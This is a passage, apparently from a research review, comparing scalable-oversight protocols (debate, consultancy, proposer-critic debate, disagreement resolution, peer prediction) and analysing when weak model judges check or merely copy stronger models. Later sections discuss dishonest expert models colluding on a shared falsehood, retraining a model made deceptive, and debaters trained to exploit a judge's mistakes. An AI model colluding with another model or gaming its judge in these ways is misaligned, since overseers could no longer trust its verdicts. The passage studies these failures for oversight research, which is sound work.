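That effect counts for little in plain accuracy when 84% of the choices are correct. If debate makes a judge accept 5 percentage points fewer of the correct choices, the judge has to reject about 26 points more of the wrong ones to keep the same accuracy. In balanced accuracy, a large improvement on wrong choices would easily outweigh a small loss on correct ones. On this evidence, a developer who trusts the model most of the time and wants the largest number of right verdicts should prefer open consultancy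 for a weak judge. A developer who is worried about the 16% of choices that are wrong has a reason to use debate.

These wrong choices were Pro 1.5's own mistakes, and they seem to have been harder to catch than assigned falsehoods. In consultancy, judges were less accurate when the consultant had chosen the wrong answer than when the experimenter had assigned it. Kenton and colleagues think this is because a strong model makes its mistakes on harder questions, whereas a coin flip assigns falsehoods on easy questions too. Tests with assigned answers may therefore overstate how well a weak judge would do on the questions where it most needs help. In their open debates, Kenton and colleagues still made one debater oppose the model's choice, but they suggest letting both debaters choose freely, even if they end up agreeing.

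### Further tests on mathematics and code

A smaller attempt to replicate the closed-task results used 100 GSM8K problems, each with a wrong answer and a false proof written for the experiment. It used one-round debates, seven debater models, and four judges ranging from Llama 2 7B to GPT-4o. Debate did only slightly better than consultancy and did not consistently beat direct answering. But with 100 problems and a judge that is right around 70% of the time, a gain has a standard error of about 6.5 points if results are not paired by problem, so the experiment could have detected only a very large difference between the judges' gains.

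GPT-4o was one of the most capable of the seven debaters, but both Llama judges found it the least persuasive, and no judge ranked it higher than fifth. Both GPT judges ranked GPT-3.5 Turbo first, and the Llama 2 7B judge ranked Llama 2 13B first. More persuasive debaters did not make the judges more accurate. Either the judges weren't reliably rewarding better mathematics, or the stronger models made less effort when arguing for wrong answers, which would also have lowered their ratings. Judges also seemed to prefer debaters from their own model family, as Kenton and colleagues suspected their Gemini judges did.

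Elasky and Nakasako, two of the researchers who later had more success with proposer-critic debate on code and logic, report mostly negative results from a test of ordinary debate on coding and reasoning tasks. Debate did worse than consultancy in 11 of 16 conditions. If each condition were a coin flip, a split at least that uneven would happen about one time in five, so the result doesn't establish that debate is worse, though it suggests that debate has no dependable advantage. A more damaging finding is that showing the judge only the debaters' answers, without their arguments, worked at least as well as either protocol.

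They trace the problem to cases where both debaters were wrong. Judges tended to endorse whatever sounded plausible, and did so more after reading a debate. Kenton and colleagues could not have observed that failure, because one of their two answers was always correct. On an open-ended task such as writing a program, a judge must also be able to reject both sides, and a protocol in which the judge only picks the debater who argued better gives it no practice in doing so.

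Elasky and Nakasako found that on ARC-AGI, a set of abstract pattern puzzles, choosing the best of four speeches helped debate more than it helped consultancy. Kenton and colleagues had found no substantial benefit from a similar selection method. Elasky and Nakasako think that training debaters could therefore improve debate's results relative to consultancy, but they call this speculative.

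## Whether the judge checks the critic or repeats it

After their mostly negative results in February 2026, Elasky and Nakasako concluded that the judges, the small models GPT-5-nano and Qwen3-4B, were the bottleneck. In May, with Goyal, they published tests of proposer-critic debate that included some much stronger judges, and in June they added mathematics. This time debate beat consultancy in five of eight pairings.

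Elasky and colleagues used one model as both proposer and critic in each pairing, and a smaller or older model from the same family as the judge. The critic opens by saying whether it agrees with the solution and why. Both sides then write speeches simultaneously in each of two rounds. The study compared debate with full open consultancy and with the opening-only version, in which a "bare judge" sees the solution without a defence.

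The tasks were 976 competitive programming problems, 120 ARC-AGI-2 puzzles and about 740 olympiad mathematics problems. In an ARC-AGI-2 puzzle, the solver infers a rule from a few example grids and must produce the next grid exactly.

In one programming problem, the program receives two numbers, n and s, and must build a tree of n nodes whose subtree sizes add up to s, or report that no such tree exists. The smallest possible total is 2n − 1, which occurs when every node except the root is a direct child of the root. With three nodes, that is 3 + 1 + 1 = 5. The proposer's program rejected only totals below n, so it would try to build a three-node tree with a total of 3. Without a critic, the judge worked through the examples supplied with the problem, marked them as passed, and accepted the program. When the critic pointed out the true minimum, the judge rederived it, tried n = 3 and s =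 3, and rejected the program.

### Two baselines

The table gives macro-F1 scores from the revised post by Elasky and colleagues. Gains are in points, where one point is 0.01. Numbers such as 122B are model sizes in billions of parameters.

| Task | Debaters | Judge | Bare judge | Full consultancy | Debate | Gain over consultancy | Gain over bare judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 0.719 | 0.766 | 0.906 | +14.0 | +18.7 |
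| Puzzles | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.621 | 0.615 | 0.773 | +15.7 | +15.2 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 0.661 | 0.692 | 0.833 | +14.0 | +17.2 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 0.789 | 0.777 | 0.791 | +1.4 | +0.2 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | 0.729 | 0.741 | 0.739 | −0.2 | +1.0 |
| Maths | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 0.641 | 0.535 | 0.690 | +15.5 | +4.9 |
| Maths | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 0.750 | 0.682 | 0.746 | +6.4 | −0.4 |
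| Maths | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | 0.625 | 0.541 | 0.575 | +3.4 | −5.0 |

(Rounding accounts for differences of 0.1.)

gpt-oss-20B seems to have scored higher with debate than with full consultancy on maths but not on code, and on both tasks it scored no higher with debate than with the solution alone. On maths, the proposer's defence of its own solution lowered every judge's score by 7 to 11 points, and for gpt-oss-20B the critic only made up for that loss. Qwen3-4B scored lower with a full debate than with the solution alone. A developer who currently has a model grade answers directly would therefore have gained from debate in four of the eight pairings.

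On code, the experiment was large enough to rule out all but small gains over consultancy for the two judges that didn't improve. The upper bounds of the 95% intervals are 3.7 points for gpt-oss-20B and 3.1 for Qwen3-4B.

The choice of baseline also affects which mistakes debate seems to correct. Compared with full consultancy, debate cut wrong acceptances from 18% to 8% of all verdicts for Gemini 3 Flash, from 28% to 19% for Opus 4.5, and from 16% to 9% for Qwen3.5-35B on code. Wrong rejections hardly changed. Elasky and colleagues stress the drop in wrong acceptances because these do the most harm in training. But compared with Opus 4.5 as a bare judge, debate's whole gain came from cutting wrong rejections from 21% of verdicts to 1%, while wrong acceptances rose from 16% to 19%.

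Nearly all of the benefit came from the critic's first message. For the three judges that gained on code or puzzles, removing the later speeches left 94% to 99% of verdicts unchanged. On code, using double consultancy instead of a single consultant didn't significantly change Qwen3.5-35B's score, and the additional one-sided argument lowered the score of the weaker judge, Qwen3-4B, by 5.6 points.

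### The dispute over macro-F1

Julian Michael, who led the 2023 experiments with human debaters, objected in the comments that F1 favours judges who give both verdicts about equally often. Consultancy makes judges say "correct" more often, so debate could score higher without making judges better informed. In his example, half of all answers are correct and two judges guess at random. One says "correct" half the time and gets an F1 of 0.5, while the other says it 90% of the time and gets 0.18. Those figures are for a single verdict, and macro-F1 would narrow the gap but not remove it, with scores of 0.50 and 0.40.

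Elasky and colleagues accepted the general point and calculated how much it mattered. On code, Qwen3.5-35B accepted 79% of solutions with debate and 86% with consultancy. Random judges with those acceptance rates would differ by only about 1 point of macro-F1, compared with the 14 points observed. They also defended macro-F1 as a corrective to plain accuracy, since a judge who accepted every solution in the Opus consultancies would be 60.8% accurate but have a macro-F1 of only 0.378. Michael had asked for the accuracies, and they posted debate's gains over full consultancy:

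| Task and judge | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Puzzles, Gemini 3 Flash | +10.8 | +14.0 (6.3 to 22.1) |
| Puzzles, Opus 4.5 | +10.9 | +13.1 (4.8 to 21.2) |
| Code, Qwen3.5-35B | +7.6 | +14.3 (10.8 to 17.5) |
| Code, gpt-oss-20B | +1.3 | +1.1 (−1.1 to 3.1) |
| Code, Qwen3-4B | +0.6 | −0.7 (−3.9 to 2.4) |
| Maths, Qwen3.5-35B | +2.5 | +6.3 (3.2 to 9.5) |
| Maths, gpt-oss-20B | +5.0 | +5.8 (2.6 to 9.2) |
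| Maths, Qwen3-4B | +1.5 | +2.3 (−0.8 to 5.2) |

The same five pairings gain on every measure, so the choice of macro-F1 didn't create the effect. Their reported gains in Youden's J are also significant, but J is twice the balanced accuracy minus 1, so this isn't separate evidence. Michael's worry does seem justified for one pairing. On maths, Qwen3.5-35B gained 15.5 points of macro-F1 but only 6.3 of balanced accuracy. Its gain is as large as those of the frontier models on puzzles by macro-F1, but less than half as large by balanced accuracy.

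### A better critic, and a judge who checks

Every debater was better at checking solutions than at writing them. That may give a critic something to add, but it doesn't explain why debate helped some judges and not others. On code and puzzles, the debaters solved 60% to 74% of the tasks and classified 76% to 91% of solutions correctly, including in the pairings where debate had no effect.

Elasky and colleagues propose instead that debate helps when two conditions are both met. The critic must be better than the unaided judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge must check the critic's objection rather than just summarize it. To measure checking, they had a Claude Opus model read samples of the judges' correct verdicts and record, among other things, whether the judge had done its own derivation.

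In the next table, "critic's lead" is the critic's macro-F1 minus the bare judge's, calculated from the preprint's counts of each critic's right and wrong stances. The ranges cover the versions with and without later speeches.

| Task and judge | Critic's lead | Debate's gain over bare judge | Judge checks, no critic | Judge checks, with critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzles, Gemini 3 Flash | +18 | +19 | 78–88% | 91–100% |
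| Puzzles, Opus 4.5 | +12 | +15 | 98–100% | 100% |
| Code, Qwen3.5-35B | +19 | +17 | 94–99% | 97–98% |
| Code, gpt-oss-20B | −6 | 0 | 67–82% | 16–31% |
| Code, Qwen3-4B | +1 | +1 | 61–67% | 25–53% |

The two conditions pull in opposite directions as judges get stronger. A stronger judge is more likely to check what the critic tells it, but it is also closer to the critic's own level and has less to learn. Let C be the critic's score, B the bare judge's score, and u the share of the critic's lead that the judge manages to use. Then

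gain over bare judge = u × (C − B)

Suppose the critic scores 85%, and each judge gains some fraction of the critic's lead over them. A weak judge who scores 60% alone and gains a tenth of the lead improves by 2.5 percentage points. A middling judge who scores 70% and gains four-fifths of it improves by 12. A strong judge who scores 83% and gains all of it improves by only 2. Under conditions like these, debate should help middling judges most, as in the toy model of disputed steps.

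The evidence that the critic's lead matters is good for a sample of only five pairings. When the critic was well ahead of the judge, the gain was nearly as large as the lead. The evidence that checking matters is much weaker, because both judges that stopped checking also had critics with no real lead over them. In the Qwen3-4B pairing, a judge that copied the critic on every problem would have scored about the same as one that ignored it. A proper test needs a critic that is far ahead of a judge that only summarizes. For example, Qwen3-4B could have judged the debates of Qwen3.5-122B, but it judged only those of Qwen3.5-35B.

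The distinction between checking and summarizing is also less clear in the transcripts than in the table. In one problem, the proposer's program printed 4 for n = 0, where the correct answer was 1. The critic identified this case, though it misstated what the program would print. The gpt-oss-20B judge wrote a table of test cases in which the program printed 1 because of a special rule for n = 0 that didn't exist, then dismissed the critic's objection with 99% confidence. Elasky and colleagues present this as the typical failure of a judge that summarizes, but it looks more like a judge that tried to check, or pretended to, and got it wrong. Nobody has compared the Claude reviewer's labels with a human's, so the size of the drop for gpt-oss-20B (from 67% or more to 31% or less) is more trustworthy than any individual rate.

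### Is there a capabilities threshold?

Elasky and colleagues rewrote the summary of their original post after feedback that it undersold the paper. They now say that debate improved on the baselines when the judge was above "a capabilities threshold". They are more cautious in the preprint, where they report that the judge's raw capability does not predict which pairings gain.

The most direct measure of capability in the paper is the share of tasks a judge can solve alone. On code and puzzles, the judges that gained solved 12.5% (Gemini 3 Flash), 28.8% (Opus 4.5) and 65.2% (Qwen3.5-35B). Those that didn't gain solved 59.0% (gpt-oss-20B) and 52.0% (Qwen3-4B). No single threshold separates the two groups, but Gemini 3 Flash and Opus 4.5 had much harder tasks. On code alone, the best of three judges gained and the other two didn't, which would fit a threshold between 59% and 65%. But if one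 of the three had gained for reasons unrelated to strength, it would still have been the best judge a third of the time.

If judge strength means skill at evaluating solutions, the order is nearly reversed. The three judges that gained on code and puzzles scored 0.62, 0.66 and 0.72 as bare judges, and the two that didn't gain scored 0.73 and 0.79. By this measure, debate may stop helping judges above a certain strength, but there is no sign that a judge can be too weak to benefit. Part of this pattern is automatic, because a lower bare score makes the gain over it larger.

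General capability fits the threshold claim better. Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash come from frontier companies, and both gained. But they were the only judges given the puzzles, and Elasky and colleagues acknowledge that they can't cleanly separate the critic's lead from broader differences in capability. The revised post calls the threshold "domain-dependent", so gpt-oss-20B could be above it on maths and below it on code, but that exception isn't needed when the baseline is the judge alone.

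The February study gives the claim some support from a weaker judge. GPT-5-nano judged answers to an earlier set of ARC puzzles, and was right 72.6% of the time with proposer-critic debates between copies of GPT-5-mini and 78.0% with consultancy. Debate therefore lowered its accuracy by about 5 points, on a task similar to the one where stronger judges later gained 11. But when Elasky and Nakasako picked the best of four versions of each speech, the same judge was right 80.1% of the time with debate and 75.0% with consultancy. If there is a threshold, better arguments from the debaters can move a judge across it.

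The most striking failure in that study is probably weak evidence about the effect of judge strength. On coding problems with two proposers, GPT-5-nano endorsed 90% of wrong solutions after a debate and 30% without one. According to the later preprint, that rise came from ambiguous problems and faulty tests, which can make a reasonable solution count as wrong.

### The same debates, with the judge and prompt changed

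The best evidence about judge strength is in the preprint's appendices. Elasky and colleagues had the code transcripts from Qwen3.5-122B judged again, first by the usual judge, Qwen3.5-35B, and then by Qwen3.5-122B itself. The problems, solutions and speeches stayed the same, which removes most of the confounds in comparisons between pairings.

They also varied the judge's prompt. The original told the judge to trace an example through the program, to treat the proposer's defence as biased, to find a specific failing input before rejecting a solution, and to lean towards "correct" when in doubt. The simpler prompt left out all four instructions.

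| Judge and prompt | Bare judge | Full consultancy | Critic's opening only | Full debate | Full debate's gain over consultancy | Opening's gain over bare judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35B, original | 0.661 | 0.692 | 0.846 | 0.833 | +14.0 | +18.5 |
| 35B, simpler | 0.746 | 0.774 | 0.847 | 0.847 | +7.3 | +10.1 |
| 122B, original | 0.801 | 0.805 | 0.847 | 0.837 | +3.3 | +4.6 |
| 122B, simpler | 0.788 | 0.820 | 0.846 | 0.839 | +1.9 | +5.7 |

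All the gains are statistically significant except the gain of 1.9. Scores stay within 1.4 points of each other across judges and prompts when there is a critic, but range from 0.66 to 0.82 without one.

Debate and judge strength are clearly substitutes here. Replacing the 35B judge with the 122B judge reduced debate's gain over consultancy by 10.7 points under the original prompt and by 5.4 under the simpler one. The paper doesn't test these reductions, but its confidence intervals imply that they are about 4.7 and 2.8 standard errors from zero if the gains are independent. Debate also closed a smaller share of the distance between the consultancy score and a perfect score for the larger judge, so a ceiling effect doesn't explain the reductions. That share fell from 46% to 17% under the original prompt and from 32% to 11% under the simpler one.

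Changing the prompt had a similar effect to changing the model. For the 35B judge, the simpler prompt raised the consultancy score by 8 points and the debate score by only 1, so half of the original 14-point gain came from instructions that had made the judge worse at evaluating solutions on its own. The original prompt seems to have led it to report bugs that didn't exist. In one debate, the proposer and critic correctly agreed that a program was correct, but the judge wrote that the program would overwrite the last item in a list by writing to position −1, even though the line just above prevented this. The remaining 7.3-point gain is therefore the better estimate for this judge, as Elasky and colleagues say.

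The results suggest that a developer can use a critic instead of a better judge. The 35B judge with only the critic's opening message outscored the 122B judge without a critic, under either prompt. The opening message raised the estimated price of a verdict only from 1.6 to 2.1 cents. Once the critic was added, using the larger judge did not improve results.

The gain remained when the same model served as proposer, critic and judge. As critic, the model had a macro-F1 of about 0.86, but it scored only about 0.80 when judging without a critique, perhaps because the two roles had different prompts. Having a model review a solution again in a different role can therefore help even when the critic and judge have the same general capability. In Kenton and colleagues' study, however, Gemini Pro 1.5 was less accurate when it judged debates between copies of itself than when it answered directly,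 though one debater in that study always had to defend a wrong answer.

These results come from one family of models on one kind of task. The weakest judge in these debates was Qwen3.5-35B, so the results could miss a threshold among weaker judges. An attempt to swap the judge in the smaller Qwen pairing failed because the new judge, Qwen3.5-4B, kept repeating itself. Debate scores also aren't always this stable. With gpt-oss-20B as the judge, the simpler prompt lowered the debate score by 5.5 points and the judge's score without debate by 6.9, partly because the judge stopped formatting its verdicts properly. Debate still made no significant difference to that judge under either prompt.

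### Signs of rubber-stamping

A score that doesn't depend on the judge could mean that both judges check the critic equally well. It could also mean that both repeat what the critic tells them. In the revised post, Elasky and colleagues suspect the judge is "likely just rubber stamping", despite instructions to check for itself. They report how the judge's recall changed on code when the critic was wrong:

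| Judge | Recall when critic is right | Recall when critic is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20B | 0.90 | 0.56 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 0.88 | 0.47 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.78 | 0.52 |

(The post doesn't specify which verdict the recall refers to.)

The drops are large, but a judge who always copied the critic would have a recall of 1 in the first column and 0 in the second. These judges resisted a wrong critic about half the time. Problems that mislead a critic are probably also harder for the judge, which would lower its recall even if it never read the critique.

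The overall error rates are more informative. On code, the Qwen3.5-122B critic was wrong about 10.7% of solutions, and its Qwen3.5-35B judge was wrong about 12.1%. On the puzzles, Gemini's critic was wrong 9.1% of the time and its judge 8.3%. Judges that checked carefully and made different mistakes from their critics should have caught some of the critics' errors and had much lower error rates. In both cases, a developer could have used the critic's stance as the verdict with little or no loss of accuracy. Oddly, the judge that improved most on its critic on code was gpt-oss-20B, with 16.9% errors against the critic's 20.3%, even though the reviewer found that it rarely checked anything.

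Checking rates of 91% to 100% make rubber-stamping unlikely, but a judge can perform a check without learning anything from it, as the judge in the tree problem did when it ticked off the supplied examples. When judges accepted a wrong solution to a puzzle, they had nearly always adopted the proposer's rule and checked the solution only against that rule. Judges and critics may also share blind spots, since every judge came from the same model family as its critic. A commenter proposed trying judges from other families, and Elasky and colleagues replied that they expected shared failures to matter and would run the test.

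Other research on model judges makes copying plausible. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) tests judges that can see an earlier score for the work they are grading. According to *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026), judges in such tests move towards the earlier score even when told to disregard it. In the second paper's own experiment, judges had to notice when a document was out of date. They caught fewer outdated documents after reading a true note that no replacement was on record, even though they had both documents in front of them. But judges given a wrong reference answer often ignore it.

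Copying the critic can work in these experiments because the protocol isn't adversarial, which was Michael's other objection. Elasky and colleagues plan to train models on a strictly competitive version and a partly cooperative one. In the partly cooperative version, the proposer and critic compete for reward when they disagree, receive nothing when they rightly agree, and are both penalized when they agree on a wrong solution. If strict competition taught critics to object to everything, copying would stop working, and a stronger judge might again be worth using.

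## Protocols in which the experts settle the matter themselves

If a judge only repeats the critic's verdict, a developer might as well let the stronger models settle the question between themselves. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proposes a protocol close to this, called disagreement resolution.

Two experts, both stronger models than the judge, first answer a question independently. If their answers differ, each reads the other's reasoning, lists the points on which they conflict and says which expert has the better argument on each. Each expert then keeps or changes its answer and writes out its reasoning again. The exchange ends when the experts agree, or after five turns. The judge then reads their final answers and reasoning, and can accept or override a consensus. If the experts still disagree, the judge has to choose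 between their answers, though by then they should have narrowed the dispute to the point that decides it.

In one example, the experts had to make 24 from the numbers 3, 3, 7 and 7, using each exactly once, and say which intermediate result was correct. The solution is (3 + 3/7) × 7. Claude Sonnet 4 answered 3/7 and GPT-4o answered 6. After reading each other's reasoning, they swapped answers, then swapped back in the next turn. In the third turn, GPT-4o moved to 3/7 and Claude stayed there, because GPT-4o's calculation, 3 × 7 + 3, leaves out a 7. The judge accepted the consensus. The outcome was partly luck, because if Claude alone had switched in the first turn, the experts would have agreed on 6 and stopped.

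### A formula with little room for the judge

Let T be the share of contested questions on which the experts end up agreeing on the truth, and D the share on which they stay divided. Let q be the judge's skill at choosing between two answers, one of them right. If the judge always accepts a consensus, then

accuracy under disagreement resolution = T + D × q

In words, the judge is right whenever the experts agree on the truth, and right with probability q when they leave the choice to it. In a debate the experts can't change sides, so T is 0, D is 1 and accuracy is simply q. (Jiang and colleagues also allow for a judge who occasionally overrides a consensus or rejects both answers.)

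Suppose the experts agree on the truth in 65% of cases, agree on a falsehood in 31% and stay divided in 4%:

| Judge's skill at choosing | Disagreement resolution | Debate |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 67.0% | 50% |
| 68% | 67.7% | 68% |
| 90% | 68.6% | 90% |
| 100% | 69.0% | 100% |

Raising the judge's skill from 50% to 90% adds 1.6 points under disagreement resolution and 40 points under debate. Debate does better than disagreement resolution once the judge picks the right side more often than the experts are right when they agree. That threshold is q = T/(1 − D), here 65/96, or about 68%.

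By this formula, disagreement resolution and judge strength are substitutes, whether the baseline is debate or direct answering. The protocol's accuracy hardly changes as the judge improves, while both baselines become more accurate. One of the paper's theorems shows that replacing one judge with another changes the protocol's accuracy by at most D times the largest difference in the two judges' skill at choosing.

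Another theorem shows that if neither expert is more capable than the judge, some exchanges between them can leave the judge less accurate than answering alone. The proof uses two equally good experts who always settle on the first one's answer. On contested questions that answer is right half the time, so a judge who follows it drops to about 50% accuracy. This means no guarantee can cover every possible exchange, but the theorem doesn't show that a sensible exchange would do harm.

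### 620 contested questions

Jiang and colleagues tested the protocol on difficult multiple-choice questions from GPQA, SuperGPQA (a similar set covering 285 graduate-level subjects) and Humanity's Last Exam. They kept 620 on which exactly one of two experts had the right answer. The main judges were GPT-4o-mini and Gemma-3-4B, two small models. These are the average accuracies:

| | GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 | GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 Thinking | Both pairs |
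|---|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 19.2% | 19.9% | 19.6% |
| Debate | 52.2% | 46.3% | 49.2% |
| Double consultancy | 59.3% | 54.6% | 57.0% |
| Disagreement resolution | 56.5% | 67.6% | 62.1% |
| Better expert's first answer | 64.4% | 64.9% | 64.6% |

Disagreement resolution beat debate in 10 of 12 combinations of judge, expert pair and question set, and the difference was significant in eight. But debate was a weak baseline here, averaging 49.2% accuracy, slightly worse than choosing between the experts' two answers at random. On Humanity's Last Exam, the judges sided with the wrong debater well over half the time. The debates ran for five rounds, and the debaters, unlike those in Khan and colleagues' experiments, didn't draft several arguments and keep the most persuasive.

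With GPT-4o and Claude, double consultancy beat both protocols, so on average these judges did better when the experts never spoke to each other. A developer who knew which expert was better could also have beaten the 62.1% by always accepting that expert's first answer. But when the researchers reran the test on a subset in which each expert started out right about half the time, disagreement resolution averaged about 59%, so the exchange did help the experts find the truth. The exchange failed when GPT-4o and Claude discussed questions from Humanity's Last Exam, where accuracy was only 34% to 36%.

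To study judge strength, Jiang and colleagues added GPT-4 as a third judge for the GPT-4o and Claude pair and ranked the judges by their accuracy when answering alone. Disagreement resolution beat debate by 6.3 points with the weakest judge, but trailed it by 3.7 points with the middle judge and 2.8 with the strongest. Their explanation is that a stronger judge can learn from the conflict itself, while a weak one finds a consensus easier to check.

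The direction of the result matches the formula, but the evidence is thin. The experiment used three judges, one pair of experts and 367 questions. The weakest tier of judges differs from the others by 9 or 10 points, with a standard error of about 5 if we don't pair the results by question. The researchers also ranked the judges separately on each question set, so a tier can contain different models on different sets. On GPQA, GPT-4o-mini ranked below Gemma because it answered two fewer of the 126 questions correctly.

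The evidence that the judge hardly matters is better. Replacing GPT-4o-mini with Gemma as judge changed accuracy under disagreement resolution by at most 3.7 points on any question set with either pair of experts. Under debate, the same replacement changed accuracy by 4.5 to 22.4 points, though not always in the same direction.

### Who is supervising whom?

When GPT-4o-mini was the judge, the experts reached agreement on all but 12 questions. The judge accepted their consensus in 363 of 365 cases with one pair of experts and in all 242 with the other, so the experts were effectively making the decision. The protocol therefore probably doesn't help weak judges by giving them something easier to check. A judge that was checking would presumably have rejected more, because GPT-4o and Claude ended up agreeing on a wrong answer for about 40% of the contested questions.

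GPT-4o-mini was right to defer to the experts if accuracy was the only goal. It answered at most a quarter of these questions correctly by itself, so overruling the experts on its own judgment would usually have lowered accuracy. Its instructions also indicated whether the experts agreed and directed it to rely on the coherence of their reasoning rather than its own knowledge of the subject.

But a small D limits how much a good judge can improve the result, as well as how much a bad judge can harm it. In the worked example, even a judge who never chose wrongly would reach only 69%. A judge can't control the outcome of a protocol that needs almost nothing from them, unless they sometimes reject what the experts have agreed on.

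The experts' confidence would have been little help in deciding when to do so. Jiang and colleagues scored confidence by its squared error, counting "high" as a 75% chance of being right. An expert that always reported high confidence would get 0.0625 when right and 0.5625 when wrong. GLM-4.6 got about 0.07 and 0.54, so it was nearly always confident either way. This poor calibration also weakens their explanation that good calibration leads experts to the truth. Their theorem for weak judges guarantees that T is at least 1 − 8β, where β is the larger of the two experts' average squared errors. It guarantees nothing once β reaches 0.125, and the four experts' errors, averaged over all their moves, were between 0.24 and 0.27.

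Chen, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?*, report a collaborative protocol whose scores depend even less on the judge. Two models look for mistakes in another model's answer, add to each other's evidence and concede good points, but they needn't reach agreement. Changing the judge moved the average score by 0.03 points out of 100, compared with 22.88 for competitive debate. Chen and colleagues conclude that any competent judge can evaluate such balanced transcripts. However, the protocol skips the discussion if the two models initially agree, which they did on roughly 60% to 75% of the answers, so changing the judge could affect only the rest. The competitive debates covered every answer.

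Another version, which pushed the models towards consensus, performed at about the average of the two models because the stronger one gave up correct judgments to agree with the weaker one.

### When the experts share an error

Disagreement resolution starts only if the experts disagree. Suppose that, out of 100 questions, they agree on the right answer to 70, agree on a wrong answer to 10 and disagree on 20. The protocol can't correct the 10 shared errors, however good the judge is. A debate with assigned sides would at least make one expert argue for a different answer.

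Such errors are common. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that when two models are both wrong on a question with three wrong options, they pick the same one more often than the one-third of the time expected by chance. The overlap is larger for more accurate models, so with better experts, fewer of the remaining errors may show up as disagreements. On the legal questions in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that answered incorrectly picked the same wrong option 87% of the time. A vote among 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions.

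Discussion creates further shared errors. In *Who Convinced Whom?*, Batra, Thukral and colleagues (2026) compared three copies of a small open model that read each other's answers with three that reconsidered alone. Discussion raised the share of unanimous wrong answers by 3.1 to 7.4 percentage points, depending on the model. They treat three copies as equivalent to 3/(1 + 2ρ) independent voters, where ρ is the correlation between the copies' successes. After twelve rounds of discussion on questions that had divided them, three copies were equivalent to 1.02 to 1.07 voters, compared with 1.70 to 2.10 for those that reconsidered alone. A judge who sees three copies agree after discussion therefore has little more evidence than one answer would give.

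The reasons models give for changing their minds may not help the judge much either. Batra and colleagues interrupted models that had just read the others' messages and made them answer immediately. Of those that later changed their answer, about half to two-thirds already gave the new answer when interrupted, before writing any reasoning of their own. A judge who checks whether that reasoning is coherent may therefore be checking a justification written after the decision.

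Larger and more varied models have the same problem. In *From Debate to Decision*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026) had Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen-3 32B discuss questions from eight academic and professional fields. On 23.9% of 1,963 questions where the models initially disagreed, they all ended up agreeing on a wrong answer.

Their remedy returns some decisions to a person. The models state a probability for each option, and the researchers average these and use questions with known answers to set a cut-off for which options remain plausible. If more than one does, a human decides. The rule flagged 82% of the 586 wrong consensuses in the test, including those where the models had agreed from the start, but also 32% of the 3,434 correct ones. (Simply flagging every question whose leading option had an average probability below 95% worked about as well.)

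Judge strength matters again when a person decides the flagged cases. By these figures, the consensus was right in about 70% of them, so the person must be right more often than that to improve on accepting every consensus answer. The rule also requires known answers to similar questions, which may not exist for the hardest problems.

### When the experts don't cooperate

Jiang and colleagues assume that both experts are trying to find the truth. Chen and colleagues make the same assumption in their proof that collaboration beats competition, because they define collaborative models as ones that aim to inform the judge. But oversight is partly meant to establish whether a model has that aim.

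One dishonest expert could do a lot of damage by refusing to concede. GPT-4o changed its answer in 86% of its recorded moves, so a partner like it may soon give in. Two dishonest experts could agree on a falsehood, and a judge like GPT-4o-mini would almost certainly accept it. Training could teach them to do this if it rewarded both experts whenever the judge accepted their shared answer, because nearly any agreement would earn the reward, true or not. In a debate, one side's reward is the other's loss, so they can't both gain by agreeing on a lie. The experiments on disagreement resolution involved no training, so how strong this effect would be is unknown.

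A discussion may also leave the judge with less information. Wan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Deliberative Illusion*, divided the facts about ethical and news questions among several models and tracked which ones still appeared in their messages. After three rounds, between 22% and 73% of the important facts had disappeared, depending on the model, the type of question and which models could communicate with each other. Some of these facts may have been omitted just for brevity, since a fact counted as lost if no model repeated it. But a judge who reads only the final positions still wouldn't see them. Wan and colleagues also found that a single malicious model could insert false information into what remained.

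Peer prediction requires little of the judge, and the experts do not confer. In Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, a weak model predicts one strong model's answer before and after reading a second strong model's answer. The second model's reward is the increase in the log-probability that the weak model assigns to the first model's actual answer. If that probability rises from 30% to 60%, the reward is log 2, or about 0.69. Informative answers tend to receive higher rewards, and the weak model never has to decide which strong model is right.

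Qiu and colleagues used peer prediction to retrain an 8-billion-parameter model that earlier training had made deceptive. Rewards from a 0.135-billion-parameter model restored most of its lost truthfulness. Ordinary model judges did worse than guessing against deceptive models 5 to 20 times their size, while peer prediction became more resistant to deception as the size gap widened, and still worked when the gap was more than 100-fold.

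Their theorems show that no model gains by lying on its own if the others are honest, but they don't cover models that coordinate their lies. Honesty here means reporting what one believes, so models that share a mistaken belief can predict each other's answers well and earn rewards for repeating it.

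## Training debaters against weak and strong judges

When developers train a model on a judge's verdicts, the model can learn to exploit the judge's mistakes, even rare ones. A protocol's value then depends on how accurate the judge is at the start and how long it stays accurate.

Suppose a model gives three kinds of answer. Initially, 60% are correct, and the judge accepts 90% of these. Another 39% are plainly wrong, and the judge accepts 20% of them. The last 1% are wrong but convincing to this judge, and it accepts 95% of them. The judge's verdicts are therefore initially right 85% of the time. Let each training step multiply the frequency of each kind of answer by e^r, where r is the share of that kind the judge accepts, and then rescale the frequencies to sum to 100%.

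| Training steps | Correct answers | Answers the judge accepts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 63% |
| 10 | 97% | 90% |
| 50 | 83% | 91% |
| 100 | 29% | 94% |
| 150 | 3% | 95% |

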